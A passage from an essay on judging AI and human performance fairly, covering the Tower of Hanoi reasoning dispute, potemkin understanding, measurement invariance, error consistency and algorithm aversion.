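It is not always obvious which demands are auxiliary. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles, such as what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell set the same kind of puzzle in a rearranged alphabet, and the models did worse. They concluded that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a rearranged alphabet makes the solver count positions, which the models did badly without a tool. Counting is trivial for a person who can see the alphabet, so a researcher can easily miss that it is a separate demand. But if reasoning by analogy means coping with unfamiliar material, counting positions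 in a rearranged alphabet might be part of it, and the two groups could disagree about that even if they accepted every score.

### Nested sentences

People and language models have also been compared unfairly on clauses nested inside other clauses, the kind of example Chomsky used. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested both on sentences in which a verb must agree with a subject several clauses away. People did better, which seemed to show that the models were worse at nested grammar.

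Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback before the test, whereas the models got only the sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, he put a few worked examples before each test sentence to give the models a comparable introduction. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had faced.

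The examples may have taught the models what to do, but training could have taught the people too, and nobody suggested that this made the people's scores worthless. The deeper sentences also make it less likely that the models simply copied a pattern from the examples. Lampinen's result removes the evidence that people were better at these sentences, though it doesn't show that people and models process them in the same way.

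### The Tower of Hanoi

A dispute that began in June 2025 shows that it can be hard to tell whether an excuse is good. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles to test *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. Each puzzle could be made harder one step at a time.

The best known of these is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disc at a time and never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player has to move all the smaller ones to the spare peg. Then the largest disc moves once, and the smaller ones all move again, on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs need at least 2<sup>n</sup>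 − 1 moves, which is 7 for 3 discs, 255 for 8, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15. The same simple rule generates every solution, so a taller tower takes longer, but no single move is harder to find.

Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers from each model for each size of tower and had a program check every move. The models solved small towers, began to fail at seven or eight discs, and soon solved none. Near that point they also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they were well below the limit on output length. Giving them the solution method made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

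Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He had so much help from the AI model Claude Opus that he would have named it first author if the rules had allowed. He made three main objections.

One explanation was that the models ran out of space. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for 15 discs takes some 330,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But the solution for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens, and even the solution for 12 fits within the limit. Lawsen first assumed that a model must write out the whole list of moves again at each step, and so calculated that space would run out at six or seven discs, just where the models began to fail. He corrected this after readers objected. He then argued that models stop early by choice, and cited one that stopped with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

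That would explain an unfinished list, but not a wrong move. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first mistake typically came within the first 100 or so moves with ten discs, and at around move 40 with eight. They still dropped the towers of more than 12 discs.

Lawsen's objection about River Crossing was stronger. In this puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. If the boat has three seats, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had included these unsolvable puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. An examiner who gave students an unsolvable question would have to cancel it. Shojaee and colleagues later kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and pointed out that the models already did badly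 with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They were nearly always right, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues compare using such tools to using software in an integration exam, and add that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. Still, Lawsen's test shows that the models could state a correct method for a tower far beyond the size at which they failed. Since they also failed when Apple supplied the method, their difficulty seems to be in carrying it out.

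### Small slips and long lists

A sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean that the ability to reason fails at a certain puzzle size. Suppose a player gets each move right 99 per cent of the time and never notices a mistake. The chance of making all 63 moves needed for six discs without error is 0.99<sup>63</sup>, or 53 per cent. For eight discs it is 8 per cent, and for ten about one in 29,000. This player's first mistake comes at around move 100 on average, however tall the tower. An early first mistake is good evidence that a lack of space didn't cause the failure, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a failure of reasoning or an ordinary slip.

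*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this idea on a ten-disc tower with the discs' labels shuffled, so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed as it had in Apple's study, and the collapse fitted a formula for small random errors that add up. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute failures on longer versions of simple tasks to execution. They also found that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its earlier mistakes, although letting it reason before answering reduces this effect.

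Other researchers removed one suspected cause at a time. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each puzzle. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, with a single run each. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) makes separate calls to a language model for each move and chooses the move by vote.

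| Suspected cause of failure | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer too long | Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time | still failed at about 8 discs |
| Losing track of the discs | Su and colleagues supplied a tool that made each move and showed the new position | failed with fewer discs than before |
| Unsolvable puzzles | Dellibarda Varela and colleagues set only solvable River Crossing puzzles | solved 100 pairs with four seats; did worst with 4 or 5 pairs and three seats |
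| Small slips adding up | *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* had model calls vote on each move | 20 discs, over a million moves, no mistakes |

The results in the first two rows count against two natural excuses, at least for those models. However, the step-by-step test by Su and colleagues may have handicapped the model by showing it the full history of its own moves. The model often went in loops, and Sinha's group had found that a model's past mistakes make new ones more likely. The difficulty of River Crossing turned out to depend on how few safe crossings there are and hardly at all on the number of people, so even 100 pairs are easy when the boat has four seats.

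The million-move result shows that a language model can choose the right next move very reliably if something catches its occasional mistakes. The perfect record belongs to the whole system, though, and a single model working alone might still go wrong. Offices treat people the same way when they have two clerks count the cash, because a clerk who can count may still make a mistake.

Both sides in the original dispute therefore claimed too much. The failures at eight discs did not come from lack of space, but they also did not show that the models were unable to reason. *LEAD* (2026) uses a design that could have settled more from the start. It gives the model the method and asks for every move and the resulting position, so a researcher can tell whether the model chose a bad move or lost track of a disc. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers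 nine puzzles, includes GPT-5 Pro, and also describes small errors that compound until the model loses track. Even GPT-5 Pro is much older than the model behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, so we can infer little from these puzzles about what the newest models can do.

### The idealised human

Apple's researchers did not test people on the puzzles. Typing out the 15-disc solution at one move a second would take more than nine hours, and most people would presumably make a mistake long before the end. A reader who thinks the models' failures prove that they can't reason may be comparing them with a person who never gets bored or loses count.

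In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) uses the term *anthropofabulation* for the mistake of defining a mental ability in human terms while exaggerating how well people exercise it. He draws on animal psychology, where experimenters tested children on a familiar adult's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen. The experimenters overlooked the difference because they assumed that human intelligence doesn't depend on such comforts.

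Buckner applies the charge to the common complaint that machines need far more examples than people do. An infant who spends ten minutes with a new toy gets 6,000 or more views of it, because human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Buckner counts tens of thousands of examples where most people would count one. This is a useful correction, but it may not close the gap. AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, and Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000. If each glance at a toy counts as an example, each position in AlphaGo's games should count too.

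Researchers can avoid comparing a machine with an imaginary human by measuring a *human baseline*, the score that actual people get on a test. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 such baselines in 2025 and argued that the usual methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims that a model is "superhuman". They recommend, among other things, that researchers test enough people, choose them to suit the claim, give them the same questions as the model, and report how uncertain the comparison is. Readers need to know who was tested, because "better than humans" can mean better than five of the author's colleagues or better than a large sample of specialists.

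People sometimes fail the tests too. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine tests of social and everyday reasoning that researchers use on AI. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7 per cent of the time. On a test that asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The official answer for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

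On such questions, a model that disagrees with the official answer may agree with most people. Ying and colleagues recommend that tests of human-likeness use people's actual answers, including the spread of opinion, instead of a single label. They do not extend this to subjects such as mathematics, where an answer can be correct even if most people get it wrong. People's scores are still useful there because they show how unusual a machine's mistake would be for a person.

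### When an excuse is testable

This may seem to make it impossible for a machine to fail. If it gets the answer wrong, a defender can blame the wording, then the format, then the time allowed, and keep insisting that the machine has the competence. The objection is serious, because a capacity that no failure could count against explains nothing. Teachers, too, eventually stop accepting excuses from a pupil who has one for every exam.

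An excuse for a model's failure names a cause, and an assessor can often check it. If a model failed because it had no examples, it should do better when given some, and Lampinen found that it did. If it failed because it had to keep track of the discs, it should do better with a tool that tracks them, but Su's group supplied one and saw no improvement. Nobody needs to accept an excuse that names no factor, or names one that can't be removed or measured.

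The remedy must also leave the performer to do the part of the task being tested, since reading out the answers would cure any failure. So Lawsen's request for a program proves less than he hoped. With a program, the model doesn't have to type out every step, but it doesn't have to carry out the thousands of steps either, which was part of what Apple wanted to test. Before the retest, both sides should therefore say what the capacity includes. Buckner warns that people can understand a competence in different ways, so that a disagreement about values looks like one about facts. For example, someone who wants a planner may care only whether the model knows the method, while a payroll office needs every sum done.

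A remedy should work more than once. If a model solves a reworded puzzle in only one attempt out of a thousand, luck is a better explanation than hidden ability. The assessor should also offer people the same remedy, because one that helps everybody, such as extra days at the Olympiad, may not change how the model compares with them.

If the failure remains, the defender has lost that excuse and needs a new one, which must be tested in turn. No series of tests can prove that a competence is absent, as the same-different task showed, but each failed excuse makes absence more likely. Millière and Rathkopf also suggest looking inside the model. In networks trained on clock arithmetic, researchers found the general method and separated it from the memorised answers that were interfering with it. Where they can do this, they have direct evidence of the hidden competence. For most abilities of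 large language models, nobody has yet found the mechanism, so researchers have to rely on retests.

The ministry's excuse, the missing database, has to hold up across many summaries, not just the next one. Suppose the AI system now cites only real articles, but some of them don't support its claims about sea walls. The missing database excuses the earlier citation of a nonexistent article, but misreading real ones needs a different excuse.

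## What a right or wrong answer shows about a capacity

Even when a failure has no excuse, an assessor must decide how far to generalise from it. The official may be sure that the AI system misread an article even though it had the full text, and still not know whether to distrust its arithmetic. The same wrong answer can justify a broad conclusion about a person but a narrow one about a machine. Right answers raise the same problem, because people often judge what a machine can do by the tests it passes.

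### Miscounting the letters in a word

In 2024, chatbots that could solve hard equations often answered that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. Newer models rarely make this mistake. A language model receives text as numbered tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, so "strawberry" may arrive as two or three numbers rather than as letters. A model can learn the spelling from other text, but it cannot look at the word and count the letters as a reader can.

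Suppose an assessor has read good solutions to hard mathematical problems from a person and from a machine. Because either could have copied the solutions, the assessor puts the odds that each is competent at mathematics at 9 to 1. Each then miscounts the letters in a word and repeats the mistake after checking. The percentages in the first two rows are made up for the example.

| | Person | Machine |
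|---|---|---|
| Chance of the slip if competent at mathematics | 0.1% | 30% |
| Chance of the slip if not competent | 20% | 60% |
| How much likelier the slip is without competence | 200 times | 2 times |
| Odds of competence after the slip | 9 to 200 | 9 to 2 |
| Probability of competence after the slip | about 4% | about 82% |

The last two rows follow from Bayes' rule, which here divides the earlier odds of 9 to 1 by 200 for people and by 2 for machines. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 such people, 900 are competent, and about one of them miscounts, as do 20 of the other 100. A person who miscounts is therefore probably not competent. Of 1,000 such machines, 900 are also competent, but 270 of them miscount, as do 60 of the other 100, so a machine that miscounts is probably still competent.

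The assessor has applied one rule to both the AI and the person. Under that rule, the assessor would also be lenient with a brilliant mathematician who miscounted the letters in an English word she knew only by ear, because the mistake would have little to do with her mathematical ability. Fairness requires the assessor to reason from a mistake in the same way for both, though the conclusions may still differ.

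This conclusion depends on the numbers chosen, though. A ratio of 200 would be far too harsh for a hurried slip, since good mathematicians can be careless about small things. With a ratio of 5, the probability that the person is competent falls only to 64%. An assessor who likes machines can excuse any machine's failure by assuming a ratio near 1. To defend the 30% in the table, someone would have to take machines whose mathematics has been checked by experts and find out how many of them miscount letters.

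The calculation also applies only to mathematics. The slip is still evidence against both the person's and the AI's ability to count letters, and neither should be hired for work that depends on it, such as making crosswords.

### Asking the same question again

A teacher who suspects a slip asks again, and ten wrong answers from a pupil are good evidence of a real gap. Ten wrong answers from a machine may be weaker evidence, because they may all have one cause, such as the way the model receives words. An assessor might start with a 90% probability that the machine is competent and treat a wrong answer as twice as likely if it is not. If the ten answers are independent, the probability of competence drops below 1%. If they all come from one cause, they are worth little more than one answer, and the probability stays near 82%.

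Models often repeat their mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) describes a test in which six models followed paths in a picture and reported a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Independent guesses would almost never match.

An eye chart result may not mean the same thing for an AI model as it does for a person. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), four commercial models had to report which way each symbol on a chart pointed. In its fast mode, Google's Gemini repeated its own answers 96 per cent of the time but was right only 43 per cent of the time. On a chart where every symbol pointed up, Gemini and Claude in their fast modes got almost nothing right. Gemini's errors clustered on "right"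 and Claude's on "down".

Someone with blurred sight guesses at the small symbols on an eye test and is sometimes correct, whereas these models were consistently biased toward a wrong answer. Failing the test therefore does not show that they see poorly.

### Haiku and the ways people misunderstand them

If a pupil explains correctly that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables, most teachers conclude that the pupil knows what a haiku is. Suppose half the class know, and that they give the correct definition 95 per cent of the time, while the others give it 5 per cent of the time. A correct definition then raises the probability that a pupil knows from 50 to 95 per cent. A language model's training text contains the definition many times, so a model that doesn't know what a haiku is might still define it correctly 60 per cent of the time. If the other figures stay the same,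 a correct definition raises the probability that the model knows from 50 to only 61 per cent.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn the teacher's reasoning into a formal condition. Let X contain every string of text relevant to haiku, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that marks each item in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. The *human set*, F<sub>h</sub>, contains the interpretations that people might actually hold, including the mistaken ones. A *keystone set* S is a smallest possible set of items for which the following is true:

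If f is in F<sub>h</sub> and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who gets every keystone item right must have the correct interpretation, because no human misunderstanding would produce those answers. An exam can be short because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. For example, a pupil who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get haiku after haiku wrong for the same reason.

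In the following toy version, people can hold only the first three interpretations. The columns give the number of syllables in each line of three poems and the answers to "Is this poem a haiku?"

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 | 5-8-5 | 5-7-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no |
| Person who thinks the middle line has eight syllables | no | yes | no |
| Person who accepts any three short lines | yes | yes | yes |
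| Model that ignores the last line | yes | no | yes |

Among people, only those with the correct interpretation reject the 5-8-5 poem, so that poem is a keystone set by itself. The model also rejects it, but then accepts a poem whose last line is a syllable short. It has answered every keystone item correctly with an incorrect interpretation, which Mancoridis and colleagues call *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages.

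A human exam is guaranteed to work for a model only if every way the model might misunderstand a concept is also a way people might misunderstand it. Mancoridis and colleagues require the two sets of misunderstandings to be equal, but it is enough for the human set to include all of the model's. If the model could have other misunderstandings, the exam may still catch a particular one, such as accepting every poem, but the examiner can no longer count on it.

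Under the framework, any wrong answer in X, even a slip, is a departure from f\*, so by this standard a poet who once miscounts a syllable does not understand haiku. People who use the framework need some other way to separate misunderstanding from bad performance, which matters for the experiments.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and treated a correct definition as an initial sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly.

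| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | decide whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near-rhyme) | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | construct a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | complete a haiku with a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to get the first reported rate. On this scale, 1 means no better than guessing. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic objects that this makes the failures look bigger. The critic halves all three rates, to 28, 20 and 20 per cent. But Mancoridis and colleagues say they rescaled only the classification figures, so the critic's other two numbers are probably too low.

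The critic's more serious objection is that the researchers did not measure how people do. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but the argument depends on how often people who can define a concept fail to use it. Their list includes the Shakespearean sonnet. Plenty of people could give the rhyme scheme and mention iambic pentameter, as a correct definition must, without being able to write a passable sonnet. Students also memorise definitions for exams, which is why good exams include problems as well.

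The paper's best example is harder to dismiss. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When asked to fill in a missing word in an ABAB poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, and when asked about the result, it recognised the mismatch. A person who knew the scheme and could tell that the words didn't rhyme would have picked another word, unless they had to answer without pausing or correcting themselves. A model that answers without first writing out its reasoning is in roughly that position. This can't be the full explanation, though, because DeepSeek-R1 does write out its reasoning and still failed about as often as the other models.

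The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. They then checked whether the model got all of ten further questions right, and found only modest improvement. Ten out of ten is a severe demand, because someone who answers each question correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time.

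Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models contradict themselves by having each model produce an example or non-example of a concept and then judge it in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is guessing, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. GPT-4o's score is good evidence against the idea that models merely hold odd but consistent interpretations, because it suggests that GPT-4o often had no stable interpretation guiding both the examples it produced and its judgments of them.

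A second automatic test had models answer new questions related to ones they had got right, and then mark their own answers. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong. The researchers count such a disagreement as a misunderstanding whether the answer or the mark is wrong, and treat their overall rate of 0.62 (where 1 is again guessing) as a lower bound. That holds only if none of the disagreements were slips, which people also sometimes make when marking their own answers to family-tree puzzles.

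### Tests from October 2026

Other tests have also shown a gap between knowing something and using it. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave three small open models short stories about what people know and do. For example, a shopper might carry a sealed can of mouldy crisps to the till. The models are asked separately whether she knows about the mould and whether she will pay or complain. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly answered 99.4 per cent of the questions about what characters knew, but only 28.9 per cent of those about what they would do.

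Guessing between the two answers would have scored 50 per cent. The model's much lower score suggests that it consistently used a wrong method, perhaps predicting what someone who knew about the mould would do. When the researchers reminded the model of the character's state of mind, its score rose to 63.2 per cent. Much of the failure was therefore recoverable, but the reminder supplied part of the reasoning. A person who knows that the shopper is unaware of the mould hardly needs to be told that this affects what she will do. Worked examples raised the score to 66.0 per cent, but they lowered the model's score from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent on a related question about whether the character's behaviour was reasonable.

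*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, discusses both potemkin understanding and evidence that models build structure that mirrors the world. It concludes that their understanding in use is "real but uneven" and depends on how common something is in the training data. For example, some models do much worse at arithmetic in base 9, where 7 plus 5 is 13. Most people would also slow down in base 9, but someone who really understood carrying would still reach the right answer. Reasoning models do much better on unfamiliar tasks of this kind, though the overview notes that their accuracy still depends on how probable the correct answer is as text.

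This middle position seems the most reasonable. The experiments show that a correct definition was weak evidence of competence in the models tested, but not that it is equally weak evidence in the much stronger models of late 2026, or that a model that fails to apply a concept understands nothing about it.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models, because a test that works for one group of people may not work for another. Suppose a mathematics exam includes a question about cricket scores. If two pupils are equally good at mathematics, the one who has never seen cricket is more likely to get it wrong. The question also measures knowledge of cricket, so a teacher who compares the pupils' totals will underrate the one who doesn't know the game.

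A test has *measurement invariance* if people or systems with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. In symbols,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

X is the score, ξ (xi) is the trait, y is a level of the trait, and g is the group. F gives the probability of scoring at or below a given score. The formula means that once an assessor knows a test-taker's level of the trait, knowing the group doesn't help predict the score. The groups' average scores may still differ if one group has more of the trait.

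Nobody can observe ξ directly, so researchers estimate it from the pattern of answers. In a common model, the answer to question i is

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>.

Here α<sub>i</sub> is the expected score when ξ is zero, λ<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and ε<sub>i</sub> is noise. Researchers estimate α and λ separately for each group. If the estimates differ between groups by more than chance would explain, the test is not invariant in this strong sense. The letter count from the first example clearly fails this test as a question about mathematical ability, because competent people get it right 99.9 per cent of the time and equally competent machines only 70 per cent.

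### Sühr and colleagues' argument for separate tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop principled tests for AI instead. They compare the present practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

1. A psychological or educational test is an instrument that its designers calibrated on a particular population of people.
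2. Scores from two populations measure the same trait only if the test is invariant between them.
3. Hardly anyone checks this before giving a human test to a language model.
4. So a model's score does not justify saying that it has the human trait, such as intelligence or an outgoing personality.

They add that if a test is not invariant between two groups, either the test is flawed or the trait differs between the groups. So if a personality test is not invariant between people and models, either it is a bad test or personality works differently in models, if models have personalities at all.

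A score on a personality questionnaire can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 whatever the statement. Agreeing that it is talkative scores 4 for extraversion, and agreeing that it tends to be quiet scores 2, because that item is reverse-scored. The average is 3, which is within the range of trait averages in one large sample of people (2.89 to 3.66). A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the model had a normal human personality, even though it gave every statement the same answer. Sühr and colleagues report that some models do answer this way.

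Their case is strong for personality but weaker for skills. A payroll office can test a program on a good sample of its sums without asking whether the program has the human trait of numeracy, because the test is a sample of the work itself. Difficulties start when the office infers something the test did not sample. People who pass the bar exam seldom invent court cases, although the exam does not test for this. Sühr and colleagues warn against trusting AI on the strength of human exams, and give the example of three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. The example does not show that an exam score persuaded those lawyers to trust AI.

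By itself, a breach shows only that the assessor should not read the two scores in the same way. It does not show whether the test is flawed or is measuring a different trait, or that the machine lacks the intended trait. In the cricket example, the flaw is in one question, so the designer can remove it and keep the exam.

Checking for invariance is also harder with machines, because researchers need many members of each group and it isn't clear what the group is. Ten thousand answers from one model come from one test-taker, or perhaps from a distribution of possible ones. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of these are modified copies of a few originals. They consider how to choose a representative sample an open problem, which they will also have to solve for their own AI-specific tests.

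### What a test made for AI might measure

A test made for AI could leave out measures that indicate ability only in people. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, give the example of speed. Quick thinking goes with high ability in people, but small language models usually answer faster than large ones without being more able. The researchers also suggest measuring *confabulation*, the nearest thing in psychology to an AI system's hallucinations. In people this is mostly a symptom of certain neurological conditions, so an ordinary job interview does not test for it, but it may be the first thing to test in a system that writes summaries with references.

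Researchers can also do experiments on models that nobody could do on people. They can ask an identical copy of a model the same question with the answers in a different order, whereas a pupil who takes a second version of an exam may remember the first. They can also give two models the same extra training so that neither has an advantage in knowledge.

Even when only machines are compared, a total score depends on how many questions the test has on each subject. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much as chemistry in a plain average. A company could raise its model's score by training it on law, but nobody would think this had made the model more intelligent in general.

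### Why keep the human tests

Wang and colleagues recommend adapting human tests as well as building new ones. Human tests are worth keeping because we can only find out whether a test is invariant between people and machines by giving it to both. If machines took only their own tests, nobody could discover where they resemble people or show that an assessor was treating the machines unfairly.

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use human tests in this way. They converted 258 psychological experiments to a common format and gave them to 50 language models. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much blame each of several people deserves for a bad outcome. The researchers measured how closely a model's average answers followed people's, using R<sup>2</sup>, the square of the correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match. The best model reached 0.59 on written experiments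 and 0.43 on videos. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other half gave 0.93 and 0.92.

To check that poor conversions had not caused the difference, the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people. The new averages matched the original human ones with an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.84, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62. So models and people differ in these judgments, and the researchers could tell only because both had answered the same questions. The difference counts as a failure of the models only where the aim is to predict or imitate people.

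Human tests are also useful for ranking. Sühr and colleagues accept that a benchmark can reliably rank models on a set of tasks, provided that the models had the same training data. They object to inferring from a good rank that a model has a human trait. Tests made for AI would supplement human tests, and an assessor who wants both to compare a machine with people and to predict what it will do will need both kinds.

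### Equal scores with different errors

Two performers with the same score may have failed on different questions. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced *error consistency* to measure how far two performers fail on the same questions. It takes the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong, and corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose a person and a machine each answer 90 per cent of the questions correctly. If their errors have nothing to do with each other, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and an observed agreement of 0.82 would show no similarity at all. Cohen's kappa, written κ, compares the agreement above chance with the most there could be:

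κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If they actually agree on 0.91 of the questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. On 1,000 questions, each gets 100 wrong. By chance they would share 10 of those errors, but with κ at 0.5 they share 55. If they got the same 100 questions wrong, κ would be 1.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ more intuitively. Suppose two performers are equally accurate, and one copies some of the other's answers and gives the rest independently. κ is the share of answers it would have to copy to produce the observed agreement. In the example, the machine would have to copy half of the person's answers.

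κ cannot be high when two performers' accuracies differ a good deal. If one is perfect and the other is not, κ is 0, however sensible the other's mistakes are. κ is also noisy, and even with 400 questions its margin of uncertainty can span about 0.2. Klein and colleagues conclude that the difference between people and machines in earlier studies is probably real, but that many reported differences between machines could be due to chance.

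### How human are the errors of machines?

Most measurements of error consistency come from recognising objects in pictures. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 neural networks with people who had seen each picture for a fifth of a second and chosen from 16 categories, such as "cat" or "chair". On line drawings, and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ between networks and people was close to 0. The networks were more consistent with one another than the people were, although the networks' designs differed.

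Later systems come closer. The table gives κ for several sets of pictures, so its figures can be compared only within a row. *LAION-C* (2025) uses heavily distorted images. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 kinds of altered images. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tests 45 models on black silhouettes.

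| Source | Two people | Machine and people |
|---|---|---|
| *LAION-C* | not given here | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Wolff and colleagues, ordinary images | 0.43 | 0.26 to 0.31 |
| Wolff and colleagues, blurred or filtered images | 0.43 | up to 0.38 |
| Athreya and Malladi, best models | 0.49 | 0.54 to 0.59 |

Two people's errors are far from perfectly consistent with each other, so a machine's κ of 0.4 is closer to the human level than it sounds. Wolff and colleagues got their improvement by blurring the pictures before giving them to the machine, much as the eye blurs a picture seen only briefly. Part of the difference in errors therefore came from an auxiliary factor, the sharpness of the input. One such blur also lowered the machine's accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, the human average.

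That loss follows partly from arithmetic. A machine that gets everything right has no errors in common with people, so beyond a certain point greater accuracy must make its errors less like theirs. This would count against the machine under the imitation standard, but it is an improvement for anyone who wants the pictures labelled correctly.

Athreya and Malladi found that 34 of their 45 models recognised the silhouettes more accurately than people did. Of those 34, 30 were less consistent with people than people were with one another. The other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched or passed the human level of consistency. So not all machines now make inhuman mistakes, even on a task where the early networks did. But the test had only 80 silhouettes, and a model that resembled people on one kind of picture often did not on another.

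Similar errors do not prove that two performers use the same method, just as matching answers did not prove it for the two children who multiplied seven by eight. Two people who use the same method can also slip at different places, so different errors do not prove that their methods differ. Low κ is good evidence of different methods only when each performer makes regular errors, as many models do when they repeat the same mistakes.

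κ matters most to the ministry when the ministry is deciding who should check the references. Suppose 1,000 references are faulty, and a human checker and a machine each miss 100 of them. If their errors are unrelated, about 10 faulty references will get past both. That number rises to 55 if κ is 0.5, and to 100 if both miss the same ones. A machine whose mistakes are unlike a person's is therefore the better choice for a second checker, even though it may be a poor replacement for the human one.

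## How people judge the errors of machines and of people

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that many people abandoned the better forecaster after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played an admissions officer at a business school. They read real details of past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with the other students. A statistical model built on the same kind of data also made predictions. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants.

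Before choosing, one group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learnt how the applicants had actually done. A second group made 15 forecasts themselves and got the same feedback. A third group saw both sets of results, and the rest saw neither.

The model forecast more accurately than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90 to 97 per cent larger in ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it do better than the human forecaster, although in one of the four studies that made this comparison the difference could have been due to chance.

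People also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). These are the averages from the first study.

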